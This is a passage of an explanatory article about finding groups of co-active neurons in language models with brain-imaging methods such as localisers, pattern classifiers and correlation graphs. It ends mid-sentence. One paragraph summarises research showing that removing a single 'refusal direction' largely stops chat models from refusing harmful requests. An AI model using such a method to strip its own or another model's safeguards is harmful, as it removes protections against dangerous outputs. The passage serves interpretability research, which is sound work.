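# Finding groups of co-active neurons in neural networks with methods from brain imaging

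## What brain imaging measures and what a neural network lets us record

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple calculating units. These units are called neurons, after the cells of the brain, and the number a neuron puts out for a given input is called its activation. Training adjusts the connections between neurons until the outputs are good. Nobody decides what a particular neuron is for, so interpretability researchers try to find out after training.

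Neuroscientists map the brain largely by looking for regions that become active together. Some researchers now apply brain imaging methods to neural networks, treating the activations as if they were brain recordings. They search for groups of neurons that are co-active, meaning that they are active, or rise and fall, together across many inputs. They hope such a group will represent a concept, or carry out a function, that no single neuron accounts for. The methods carry over almost unchanged, but the activations are much less similar to brain recordings, and much of the difficulty in interpreting the results comes from this difference.

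### Hebb's cell assemblies

The psychologist Donald Hebb gave the classic account of concept-carrying groups of neurons, which he called cell assemblies, in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). He started from the rule that if cell A repeatedly takes part in making cell B fire, some growth or metabolic change makes A more effective at firing B. Textbooks shorten this to "neurons that fire together, wire together". Hebb did not claim the rule was original. Brown, Bligh and Garden (2021), in *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb*, quote him calling the general idea "an old one" and suggest that the cell assembly may be his more lasting legacy.

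A cell assembly is a set of neurons that act together, along with the pathways between them. Stimulating one pathway starts activity that reverberates around the circuit and continues after the stimulus ends. Hebb called a series of assemblies that become active one after another a phase sequence, and he used it to explain a train of thought.

Hebb wanted to explain why a person recognizes triangles of different shapes and sizes, even though they stimulate different points on the retina and different cells in the visual cortex. According to *Multiple Approaches to the Investigation of Cell Assembly in Memory Research*, he proposed that these different cells all lead to activity in the same assembly. He also wanted to explain why people often keep their cognitive functions after losing a substantial number of neurons, which would be surprising if each function depended on a single cell. Activity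 in some members of an assembly can "ignite" the rest, according to *Controlling neuronal assemblies*, so the group can still respond when part of it is missing. Neuroscientists have mostly used the rival idea, that a single cell represents one's grandmother and nothing else, as a contrast to assemblies.

Hebb wrote about cell assemblies before anyone could record the cells in them, and the term is still loosely defined. Researchers have applied it both to spikes that coincide to the millisecond and to slow shared changes in average firing rate, as *Cell assemblies at multiple time scales with arbitrary lag constellations* points out. They also disagree about how widely an assembly's neurons are spread. *Thinking in circuits* mentions some proposals in which they sit in one small part of the brain and others in which they are spread over distant areas. This ambiguity carries over to work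 on artificial networks, where each search method in effect defines a group in its own way.

### Voxels, blood oxygen and functional networks

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen rather than recording neurons directly. When neurons in a patch of brain become more active, nearby blood vessels widen and oxygenated blood flows in, producing the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal that the scanner detects. The smallest volume a scan resolves is a box of tissue called a voxel, and a scanning session yields one BOLD time course for each voxel. In the standard analysis, a researcher tests each voxel separately to see whether its time course correlates with a predicted one, such as a curve that rises whenever the subject is reading. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) uses data from an earlier experiment in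 which a subject's response to a single sentence is a list of about 200,000 numbers.

Each of those numbers covers a very large population of neurons. *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success* gives the usual side length of a voxel as 2 to 4 millimetres and the density of cortex as roughly 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. At that density, a 2-millimetre cube would hold about 400,000 neurons and a 4-millimetre cube about 3.2 million. A figure in *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* implies a lower density, about 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, which would cut these totals by about two thirds.

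The signal is also slow. After a stimulus, it dips slightly for a second or two, peaks at about 4 to 5 seconds, and takes roughly ten more seconds to recover, according to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*. A person speaking at an ordinary pace says about ten words before the response to the first word peaks.

Nikos Logothetis recorded electrical activity and the BOLD signal at the same time in monkeys, and found that BOLD reflects the input to a brain area and the processing inside it more than the spikes the area sends out. He was convinced by cases where the blood response was strong even though spiking had stopped entirely, as he explains in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012). He concludes that fMRI may not distinguish excitation from inhibition, and that the size of the signal can't be used to compare brain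 regions exactly. He attributes these limits to the brain's own circuitry, so he does not expect better scanners to remove them.

Even so, the slow signal has a lot of structure. Signals from distant regions rise and fall together, at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 cycles per second, even when the subject lies in the scanner with nothing to do. *Pragmatics partially segregated from Theory of Mind* describes how researchers have used such correlations since the 1990s to define large-scale functional networks. A functional network is a set of regions that repeatedly become active together, whether or not nerve fibres link them directly.

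The language network is a good example because several kinds of evidence agree on it. It consists mainly of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, on the left side in most people. Researchers can find it in a few minutes by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to strings of meaningless words. They can also find it from correlated activity alone. Braga, DiNicola and colleagues (2020) did this within individual brains in *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization*. Damage to these areas in adulthood causes aphasia, a loss of the ability to produce or understand language. In *The language network as a natural kind*, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) take the agreement between methods as a sign that the network exists in its own right and isn't a product of one technique.

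Stanford's *Brain scans reveal language-specific brain networks* (2026) reports the largest test so far, in which Cory Shain and Evelina Fedorenko analyzed 1,957 scanning sessions from 1,199 people. They first looked only at how activity varied over time, ignoring what each person was doing. One of the networks they found responded strongly to language and to little else. When they removed every recording made during a language task and searched again, they found a very similar network in each person. Its exact shape differed between people but stayed stable within each person, whatever the task. This is among the strongest evidence for any functional network, and people who search artificial networks would like to reproduce this kind of result.

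### The MLP layer and the matrix of activations

Most of these searches concern large language models, which use an architecture called the transformer. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. For a vector x at one position, the MLP layer computes

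MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ and the bias vector b₁ expand x into a longer vector, often four times as long. The function σ is then applied to each coordinate separately. The usual choices for σ push strongly negative values to about zero and leave large positive ones almost unchanged. The coordinates of the resulting vector are the hidden neurons. W₂ and b₂ then map this vector back to the original length. In a model whose vectors have 768 coordinates, a fourfold expansion gives 3,072 hidden neurons per block, and twelve blocks give 36,864.

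We can write the same formula one neuron at a time. Hidden neuron i has the activation aᵢ = σ(wᵢ·x + βᵢ), where wᵢ is row i of W₁ and βᵢ is entry i of b₁. The output of the layer is then b₂ + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ is column i of W₂. So each neuron responds to one pattern in the incoming vector and adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the outgoing one. (Many recent models multiply the result of σ by a second projection of x before applying W₂. The neuron is then a coordinate of that product.) Neurons in the same layer have no connections to each other, so two neurons are co-active on a token because both respond to the vector at that position. They cannot activate each other as members of a Hebbian assembly can, so the borrowed idea applies only to the joint activity of an assembly and not to the mechanism that produces it.

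Papers differ in what they record, and some use the word "neuron" for something other than a hidden neuron. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) analyses the output MLP(x). *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, analyses the output of the whole block. Both call the coordinates of these vectors neurons. They are units, meaning single recorded coordinates, but each is a weighted sum over thousands of hidden neurons, so any group found this way consists of mixtures of hidden neurons.

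Whatever the unit, the recording takes the same shape. A researcher runs a set of texts through the model and notes the activation of every chosen unit at every token. Stacking the texts on top of one another gives a matrix X with T rows, one per token, and D columns, one per unit. A made-up example with six tokens and four neurons looks like this:

| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
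|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| is | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| in | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| France | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| and | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Rome | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

A column corresponds to a voxel's time course and a row to a single scan. Columns 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.99 because both neurons are active on place names and nearly inactive elsewhere. Neuron 2 shows the opposite pattern, and its correlation with neuron 1 is −0.98. Neuron 4 is always active and hardly varies, so a method that counts joint activity will group it with all the others, while a method that measures joint variation will link it only weakly to them. Comparisons of conditions, correlation graphs and independent component analysis (a technique for separating mixed signals) all start from a matrix like this one.

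### Neurons with several meanings

The main reason to look for groups is that many hidden neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. For example, neuron P might be active on dates and the names of rivers, and neuron Q on dates and programming keywords. Either one alone is weak evidence about the text, but if both are active, the text probably contains a date. Neuroscientists call the same property in brain cells mixed selectivity. A common explanation in machine learning is superposition, in which several features share a limited number of dimensions. Sparse autoencoders, which learn to rewrite activations as sums of separate features, are another way to deal with polysemantic neurons.

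This work often uses attribution and ablation to judge what a neuron does. Attribution estimates, usually from gradients, how much a unit contributed to a particular output. The simplest version multiplies the unit's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it, which approximates how the output would change if the activation were zero. In ablation, the researcher actually replaces the activation with zero, an average or its value on another input, and measures the change in the output. Attribution takes less computation but gives weaker evidence. *Decoding Naturalistic Speech from fMRI with Temporal Modeling and Multimodal Alignment* (2026) uses gradient-based maps to show which brain regions a speech decoder is sensitive to, and states that the maps do not establish a causal link between those regions and the task.

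Grouping whole neurons does not always solve the problem of mixed meanings. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and carry a state along, on eleven tasks from cognitive psychology. They then compared two tasks that share no computational requirements, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two overlapping stimuli was stronger. They tested for double dissociation, long the standard test in studies of brain damage, in which removing one part must harm the first task and spare the second, and removing another part must do the reverse. In networks with the softplus nonlinearity, 74% of the units specialised in one of the tasks, and removing groups of units produced a clear double dissociation, scoring 0.59 on the paper's index. In networks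 with the tanh nonlinearity, only 30% specialised, and the index was 0.00. Searching for a better assignment of units to tasks raised it only to 0.08.

The two tasks were still separable in the tanh networks. When Saha and colleagues rotated the activation space before removing anything, the index rose to 0.37, and a more flexible linear transformation raised it to 0.47. The parts they removed were directions in the space, each spread over many units, so a search that can only return lists of neurons would have missed them. The networks were small and the comparison covered a single pair of tasks, so it is unknown how often the same thing happens in a large language model. Even so, failing to find groups of neurons is weak evidence that no organisation exists.

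### The analogy, item by item

Liu and colleagues justify using brain-imaging methods on language models by noting that fMRI signals and the outputs of a model's units both capture activity and both change over time in response to an input. They are right about these similarities, but the details of the correspondence need more care.

A voxel in brain imaging corresponds to a hidden neuron in a network. A voxel's signal measures the activity of many cells indirectly, through blood flow, while a hidden neuron's activation is the exact number that the next step of the computation uses. Saha and colleagues note that neuroscientists have looked hard for voxels that separate grammar from meaning and have found no reliable division. Because a voxel pools many cells, one that responds to both might still contain different cells for each, but a hidden neuron that responds to both has no smaller parts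 to separate.

Voxels also have positions in space, while artificial neurons within a layer do not. If we reorder the rows of W₁, the entries of b₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way, the layer computes exactly the same function, because the terms of a sum can be added in any order. Liu, Ning and colleagues rely on this, since a thief who reorders the neurons of a stolen model does not change which of them respond together. But it also means that the "spatial map" of a functional network in a language model is only a list of index numbers, and its shape in a picture has no meaning. In a brain, a compact cluster of active voxels looks more convincing than the same number of scattered ones, although neighbouring voxels share blood vessels, which may make them look more alike than their neurons are. Clustering can't provide such support in an MLP layer. *Topoformer* (2025) describes a transformer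 with a brain-like spatial layout, but its designers had to build that layout in.

Scan time corresponds to token position, though this is probably the loosest of the pairs. A scanner samples a process that unfolds over seconds, and it blurs neighbouring moments together. A transformer can process all the tokens of a text in parallel, and its activations have no lag. A token's position is its place in the text, while the computation for every token runs through the blocks from first to last. Researchers who compare the two kinds of recording directly have to align them in time. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) averages the model's vectors over all the tokens that fall within one scan and delays the result by 4 seconds. *Uncovering Brain-Like Hierarchical Patterns in Vision-Language Models through fMRI-Based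 Neural Encoding* (2025) blurs the responses of the artificial neurons with a standard curve for the blood response.

A search for groups of co-active neurons in a model doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. Shuffling the rows of the matrix, which represent tokens, leaves the correlations between its columns, which represent neurons, unchanged. However, neighbouring tokens come from the same passage and tend to share a topic, so ten thousand tokens provide far fewer than ten thousand independent observations.

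A prompt to a language model corresponds to a stimulus in a brain imaging experiment. But much of what neuroscientists know about functional networks comes from people at rest, and a language model has no resting activity because it runs only when given input. The nearest substitute is to record the model on a broad mixture of texts, and the groups found then depend on the mixture. Neuroscientists can also find the brain's language network without using language tasks, which has no easy counterpart in a text-only model because all its input is text.

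Matching neurons across language models is harder than matching regions across human brains. Human brains share a common anatomical plan, so a researcher knows roughly where to look for the language network in a new person, although averaging many brains voxel by voxel blurs its edges. Liu, Ning and colleagues argue that unrelated language models are more like separate "neural species" than members of one species. Neuron 500 in one model has no counterpart in an independently trained model. Some studies avoid this problem by using text samples in place of human subjects. Liu, Gao and colleagues, for example, do this in their group analysis by passing the samples through a single model. A group of neurons found this way recurs across texts, but it may be specific to that model.

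The last pair is lesion and ablation, where the artificial network has the advantage. A stroke permanently destroys whatever tissue the blocked vessel supplied, and the patient's brain may reorganise afterwards. After early damage to the left hemisphere, a language network can develop on the right, with no visible effect on the person's language. In an artificial network, a researcher can ablate any set of neurons, even widely scattered ones, then restore them and run the same text again. The rest of the network does not adapt unless someone retrains it. The drawback is that setting activations to zero can put the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce, and researchers can mistake the effects of that state for the loss of the function those neurons served.

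With access to a model's weights, a researcher can also record every neuron's activation on every token without measurement noise, and a second run gives the same numbers apart from small rounding differences. Neuroscientists have no comparable recordings of the brain. But 36,864 hidden neurons form about 680 million pairs, and in a limited sample of text some of these pairs will correlate by chance, much as false positives occur in brain scans with many thousands of voxels.

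## Finding groups by comparing two conditions

To find the group of units associated with a concept chosen in advance, a researcher can run the network on inputs that involve the concept and on similar inputs that do not, then keep the units whose activations differ most between the two sets. Neuroscientists call this kind of comparison a functional localiser.

### The localiser, step by step

The best-known localiser finds the brain's language network by comparing responses to sentences and nonwords. Each sentence has twelve words, and each control list has twelve pronounceable nonwords. *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* gives the example sentence "Nobody could have predicted the earthquake in this part of the country" and the nonwords "bizby", "acworrily" and "midaral". People see and read letters in both conditions, so subtracting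 the nonword response from the sentence response removes those processes and leaves the ones specific to understanding language. Researchers then compute a t-value for each voxel and keep the top 10% within each of several broad areas where most people show the effect, as *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network* describes. The procedure is still in use, and *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* presents a faster version that produces an even larger difference between the conditions.

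AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same materials to language models. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose two sets of inputs, A and B, that differ in one respect. They used 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonwords.
2. Run every input through the model and record every unit, reducing each input to one number per unit. For the language localiser, this number is the activation at the last token.
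3. Compute a test statistic for each unit.
4. Rank all the units and keep a fixed share, usually the top 1%.
5. Ablate these units, test the model on tasks that need the function, and repeat with equally many random units.

The statistic is Welch's t, which compares two averages without assuming that the two sets vary equally:

t = (m_A − m_B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

Here m is the unit's average activation over a set of inputs, s² is its variance and n is the number of inputs. A unit that averages 3.0 on the sentences and 2.5 on the nonwords, with variances of 4 and 5, has a t of about 2.6. A unit that averages 0.30 and 0.25, with both variances at 0.01, has a t of about 5.5. The second unit ranks higher, even though the difference between its averages is a tenth of the size, because its activation varies much less.

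The units in this study are the coordinates of each transformer block's output, not hidden neurons. Their activations can be negative, and *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025), which follows the same approach, takes absolute values before computing t. A unit that is always at 2 for sentences and −2 for nonwords therefore scores zero, even though it separates the conditions perfectly.

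A model with 32 blocks and 4,096 coordinates per block has 131,072 units, so the top 1% contains 1,310. The ranking covers all the layers at once. It returns 1,310 units whether or not the model contains anything like a language network, and some units will differ between the conditions by chance. Most of the evidence for such a network therefore has to come from the fifth step.

### The language network in language models

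AlKhamissi and colleagues studied 18 models, ten of them in the language experiments. They used three benchmarks: SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which test grammar, and GLUE, which tests broader language understanding. Averaging their results over the ten models and three benchmarks gives a score of 73 before ablation and the following scores after it:

| Share of units ablated | Language-selective units | Random units |
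|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 61 | 73 |
| 0.25% | 56 | 73 |
| 0.5% | 48 | 73 |
| 1% | 45 | 71 |

BLiMP tests whether a model can tell which of two sentences is grammatical, so guessing scores 50. Ablating the top 1% of language-selective units lowered the average score from 83 to 59, while ablating random units lowered it only to 81. Without their language-selective units, the models also stopped writing coherent text. Given the start of "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool" after these units were ablated, but completed the sentence normally after random ones were.

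The size of the effect varied widely between models. Ablating 46 units in Gemma-2B lowered the average score on the three benchmarks from 70 to 45, while ablating the same share of units in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct (163) lowered it from 77 to 75. Removing a random 1% of Gemma-2B's units also lowered its score by about nine points, which suggests that some units matter to almost everything the model does. A localiser may pick up these units along with those that serve language in particular.

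In *A step towards understanding machine intelligence the human way* (2025), a news item from EPFL, the Swiss university where several of the researchers work, AlKhamissi says that "probably less than 100 neurons or so", about 1% of units, are extremely relevant to language. But in the paper, 1% is between 368 and 2,048 units, depending on the model. Only smaller shares contain fewer than 100 units, such as the 46 in Gemma-2B.

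It is harder to show that the damage is specific to language. People with aphasia can often still do arithmetic or reason about other people. A text-only model receives every task in words, so a model that can't process sentences fails at everything. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find the separation seen in patients. Their experiment shows that the selected units are necessary for language, but not that other abilities would survive without them. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether they would, using 46 tasks and selecting neurons by their estimated effect on the output.

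AlKhamissi and colleagues also compared the selected units with the human language network. They used four kinds of text: sentences, scrambled words, "Jabberwocky" sentences with nonsense words in a grammatical frame, and scrambled nonsense words. The brain's language areas respond most to sentences, less to scrambled words and Jabberwocky, and least to scrambled nonsense. The selected units showed a similar pattern on new examples, and random units did not. The responses to scrambled words and Jabberwocky are the informative ones, because the researchers chose the units for responding more to sentences than to nonwords.

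They then used the units to predict fMRI responses, fitting a regression on some sentences and testing it on others. With at most 0.0625% of the model's units, the language-selective ones predicted the responses better than random ones on both datasets. With 0.5% or 1%, the difference was not significant on either dataset, even though the 1% group matters so much in the ablation tests. Perhaps any large enough sample of units contains most of the same information.

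### Mixed results for reasoning and social tasks

Neuroscientists have localisers for other functions too. The multiple demand network becomes more active as a task gets harder, whether the task is spatial, verbal or mathematical. The theory of mind network is active when people think about what others believe or want. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for its counterpart in a model by comparing ten stories in which a character holds a false belief with ten in which a photograph, map or text is out of date. For the multiple demand network, they compared 100 hard sums with 100 easy ones.

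AlKhamissi and colleagues tested ten instruction-tuned models, ablating the top 1% of units in each. On MATH, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, the average score was 37.5% before ablation, 34.3% after ablating the selected units and 35.7% after ablating random units. Guessing gives 25%, and Falcon-7B-Instruct was already at that level, so ablation could hardly lower its score. They count three models as having specialised reasoning units, including Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, whose score fell from 40% to 32% but did not fall under random ablation.

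They count four models with specialised social units, but the individual results are inconsistent. On questions about false beliefs, Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 79% to 64% without the selected units and to 70% without random ones. Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct fell from 51% to 18% in both cases. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 82% to 77% without the selected units, but to 47% without random ones.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) was a larger follow-up with more discouraging results. It tested 11 language models and five vision-language models, with up to 90 billion parameters, by ablating the top units and, as controls, random units and the units with the lowest activation. Ablating the top units did not do significantly more harm than both controls on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, ablating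 the units with the lowest activation did the most harm. Ablating the units from the arithmetic localiser even harmed performance on social questions more than ablating the units from the social localiser did.

Ten stories per condition may be too few. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, wrote localisers with 100 examples per condition and applied them to 20 models. They included a unit in the group only if it passed a significance test, and capped the group at 1% of units. Averaged over all models and localisers, ablating the group lowered performance on theory of mind tasks by 0.25 on the scale of their regression, only 0.06 more than ablating an equal number of units that did not respond to the contrast. The difference is statistically credible, but most of the drop did not depend on which of the two sets was ablated.

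*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) applied these contrasts to Topo-Omni, a model fine-tuned so that similar units lie close together on an artificial sheet. The reported selectivity, measured as d′ (roughly the distance between the average responses to two conditions, in standard deviations), was 1.39 for language, 0.54 for multiple demand and 0.15 for theory of mind. At 0.15, the responses to the two conditions overlap almost completely. The ablation experiments concerned vision, where suppressing face-selective units reduced face identification to nearly zero and largely spared other categories. The evidence for a localised multiple-demand or theory-of-mind group therefore remains much weaker than the evidence for a language group.

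### The choice of control condition

A localiser finds units that respond to any difference between the two conditions, including differences the researcher did not intend. The two studies led by AlKhamissi both report multiple demand units, but the 2025 study compared hard sums with easy sums, and the 2026 study compared arithmetic with questions about stories. A unit that responds to digits would score low in the first comparison, because both conditions contain digits, but high in the second. The two groups of units may therefore not do the same job, even though they share a name.

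Controls designed for people can also lose their purpose in a model. Neuroscientists use nonwords to subtract brain activity due to vision and letter recognition, but a text-only model doesn't see or recognise letters. For a model, a string of nonwords is mainly very improbable text, so some of the "language" units may be responding to how predictable the input is. Sentences and nonword strings also split into tokens differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every input to twelve tokens, which keeps most of a twelve-word sentence but probably removes much of a nonword string.

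The results of Tsvilodub and colleagues' social localisers depended strongly on which conditions were compared. One localiser compared literal statements with irony and deceit, and selected units mainly in the last layers. Another compared beliefs and desires with physical descriptions and outdated photographs, and selected units in the middle and later layers. Removing the selected units clearly did more harm than the control ablation only for the belief localiser and one based on economic games. Removing either of these groups hurt the models' ability to keep track of objects about as much as it hurt social reasoning, so the groups may serve a more general skill.

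One remedy is to use several controls at once. Tsvilodub and colleagues compute a t-value for every pairing of a target set with a control set, and score each unit by its lowest t-value. A unit scores highly only if it responds more to every kind of target than to every kind of control. This stricter rule kept roughly half to two thirds of the same units, but it did not make the ablation effects credibly larger.

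Another remedy is to make the two conditions almost identical. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared sentences such as "The keys are on the table" with ungrammatical versions ("The keys is on the table") for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. They split the pairs for each phenomenon in half and ran the localiser on each half. The two groups it found shared between 63% and 95% of their units. When they divided grammatical sentences into two arbitrary conditions, the overlap was about 1%, the level expected by chance.

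These groups are very reproducible, but the effect of ablating them varies widely. Ablation lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop was 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B but only 0.8 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between how reproducible a group was and how much ablating it lowered accuracy, so a unit can respond reliably to a concept without the model relying on it.

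### From single units to patterns

A localiser tests each unit separately, so it can miss information that several units carry together. Suppose unit 1 outputs c + z and unit 2 outputs z, where c is 1 in condition A and 0 in condition B, and z is an unrelated quantity that varies a lot from input to input. Unit 1 then barely distinguishes the conditions, and unit 2 doesn't distinguish them at all, but subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 gives c exactly.

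Multi-voxel pattern analysis looks for this kind of joint information in brain scans. James Haxby and colleagues made the approach famous in 2001 with an experiment in which people looked at faces, houses, cats, bottles, scissors, shoes, chairs and scrambled pictures. As *The PyMVPA BIDS-App* recounts, they found distinct patterns for a category even in areas that respond most to something else. This challenged the conventional view that each category belongs to the region that responds to it most. *Decoding the Brain* explains that older analyses missed these patterns because they averaged activity over all the voxels in a region, which hides any pattern within it.

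The usual method today is to train a classifier, a program that predicts the condition from many voxels at once. A linear classifier computes

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

where each a is a voxel's response and each w is a weight learned from examples, and the sign of the score decides between two conditions. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* applies such classifiers to Haxby's data, which contain 12 runs per person. It trains on 11 runs and tests on the one left out, so success requires a pattern that repeats. The mistakes are informative too. In the same data, *MVPA-Light* found that a classifier tends to confuse faces with cats and inanimate objects with other inanimate objects.

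A large classifier weight doesn't show that a unit represents the concept. In the example above, the best classifier gives unit 2 a weight of −1, although unit 2 carries no information about the condition by itself. An ordinary classifier also gives some weight to every unit, so it doesn't pick out a small group.

Wes Gurnee and colleagues addressed this second problem for language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). Their method, sparse probing, limits a classifier to at most k neurons. Setting k = 1 finds the neuron most informative about a feature, and raising k shows how many neurons it takes to read the feature well. They looked for more than 100 features in seven models. In early layers, small combinations of polysemantic neurons often represented a feature such as a particular two-word phrase. In middle layers, they found single neurons that seemed dedicated to broader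 features, such as text being in French.

Later work has also ablated the selected neurons, since a classifier shows only that information is present. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), ablating the key neurons for adjectives changed the part of speech in 59% of cases, compared with 4% for random neurons. For nouns, the figures were 22% and 5%.

*Representation Engineering* (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2023) looks for a direction in a model's internal vectors instead of a list of neurons. Its method, Linear Artificial Tomography, is named after the tomography used in brain scanning. The method records the model's internal vectors on pairs of inputs that differ in a concept such as honesty, and subtracts one vector from the other in each pair. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Projecting a new vector onto this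 direction gives a score for the concept.

A direction can involve every unit in a layer, so it can capture organisation that a list of units would miss. In the tanh networks, for example, rotating the activation space revealed two separable tasks. Researchers have since used directions widely to control models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues took the difference between the average activation vectors for harmful and harmless instructions. Removing that direction largely stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The method compares two conditions as a localiser experiment does, but it produces a direction instead of a group of neurons.

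### Naming the concept in advance

In all these methods, the experimenter has to name the concept before the search begins, so she can only find groups for distinctions that she thought to test, and her categories may not match the model's. The 67 phenomena that Kryvosheieva and colleagues studied fall into 12 categories from linguistic theory. The units for three kinds of agreement, such as that between a subject and its verb, overlapped by 15% to 23% with each other, and by only 6% to 8% with the units for phenomena unrelated to agreement. Quantifier phenomena shared very few units, although the units for each one were reproducible. A researcher who had run a single "quantifier" localiser would have found a group, and might never have learned that the model uses mostly different units for different quantifier phenomena.

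Topo-Omni partly gets around this. AlKhamissi and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group video clips by the model's features, and only then looked at what the clips in each cluster had in common. One cluster contained faces, which confirmed that the method could recover a known category. Two others contained animals and natural landscapes. The researchers used these clips to build new contrasts and found matching responses in human fMRI data, mainly in the prefrontal cortex, where neuroscientists had not described such regions before. The result comes from one dataset, and nobody has yet tested whether those regions are necessary for recognising animals or landscapes.

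## Building graphs of neurons whose activity is correlated

Researchers can also search for groups without first choosing a concept. They treat each unit as a node in a graph, link units whose activations rise and fall together, and look for sets of nodes with many links among themselves. Neuroscientists build functional networks from fMRI recordings in much the same way.

### From activations to links

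The search starts from the matrix of activations, whose rows can be tokens or whole texts. The researcher first standardises each unit, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a unit ranging from 0 to 100 counts no more than one ranging from 0 to 1. She then computes the Pearson correlation of every pair. For units i and j, with activations aᵢ(t) and aⱼ(t) on input t and averages āᵢ and āⱼ, it is

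rᵢⱼ = Σₜ (aᵢ(t) − āᵢ)(aⱼ(t) − āⱼ) / √( Σₜ (aᵢ(t) − āᵢ)² · Σₜ (aⱼ(t) − āⱼ)² )

The result runs from −1 to 1. For standardised units, it is simply the average product of the two activations.

Most of these correlations are weak, so the next step is to keep only the strongest. Some researchers keep every link above a threshold, such as 0.5. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) instead keeps the 20 strongest links of each unit, positive or negative. This rule leaves no unit out, but it also gives links to units that have no real partners. With 4,095 possible partners per unit and only 1,000 texts, a unit's 20 largest correlations would be about 0.09 or more by chance, even if all the units were independent.

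The last step is community detection, which divides the graph into groups of nodes that are linked more strongly to each other than to the rest of the graph. The same steps work when the nodes are learned features, or when the links come from attributions.

In 2021, Vitor Horta and colleagues built such graphs for image networks and called them co-activation graphs. The nodes included both hidden neurons and output classes, and the researchers used the links to find classes that the network treats as similar. In 2022, Zhengyan Zhang and colleagues used co-activation to save computation in a method called MoEfication. They split each MLP layer of a trained transformer into groups of neurons that tend to be active together, then ran only some of the groups on each token.

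### A worked example with six neurons

Suppose we record six neurons on eight short texts. Some texts are recipes, some contain digits, some contain commands and some are in French:

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French recipe with digits and commands | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| English recipe with digits | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
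| English recipe with commands | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| French recipe | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| English manual with digits and commands | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| French timetable with digits | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| French notice with commands | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| English poem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Neurons 1, 2 and 3 respond to recipes. Neuron 1 also responds more weakly to digits, and neuron 2 also responds more weakly to commands. Neurons 4 and 5 respond to French, and neuron 5 also responds weakly to digits. Neuron 6 responds to anything that isn't French.

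Seven of the fifteen pairs have nonzero correlations. Neuron 3 correlates at 0.89 with both neuron 1 and neuron 2, which correlate at 0.80 with each other. Neurons 4 and 5 correlate at 0.89. Neuron 6 correlates at −1.00 with neuron 4 and at −0.89 with neuron 5. Neurons 1 and 5 correlate at 0.20 because both respond a little to digits. With a threshold of 0.5, this last link disappears and the graph splits into two triangles.

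The link between neurons 1 and 2 exists only because recipes drive both of them. Among the four recipes, neuron 1 has the activations 6, 6, 4 and 4 and neuron 2 has 6, 4, 6 and 4, which gives a correlation of zero. Among the four other texts, the correlation is zero too. Statisticians remove the influence of a third variable by computing a partial correlation:

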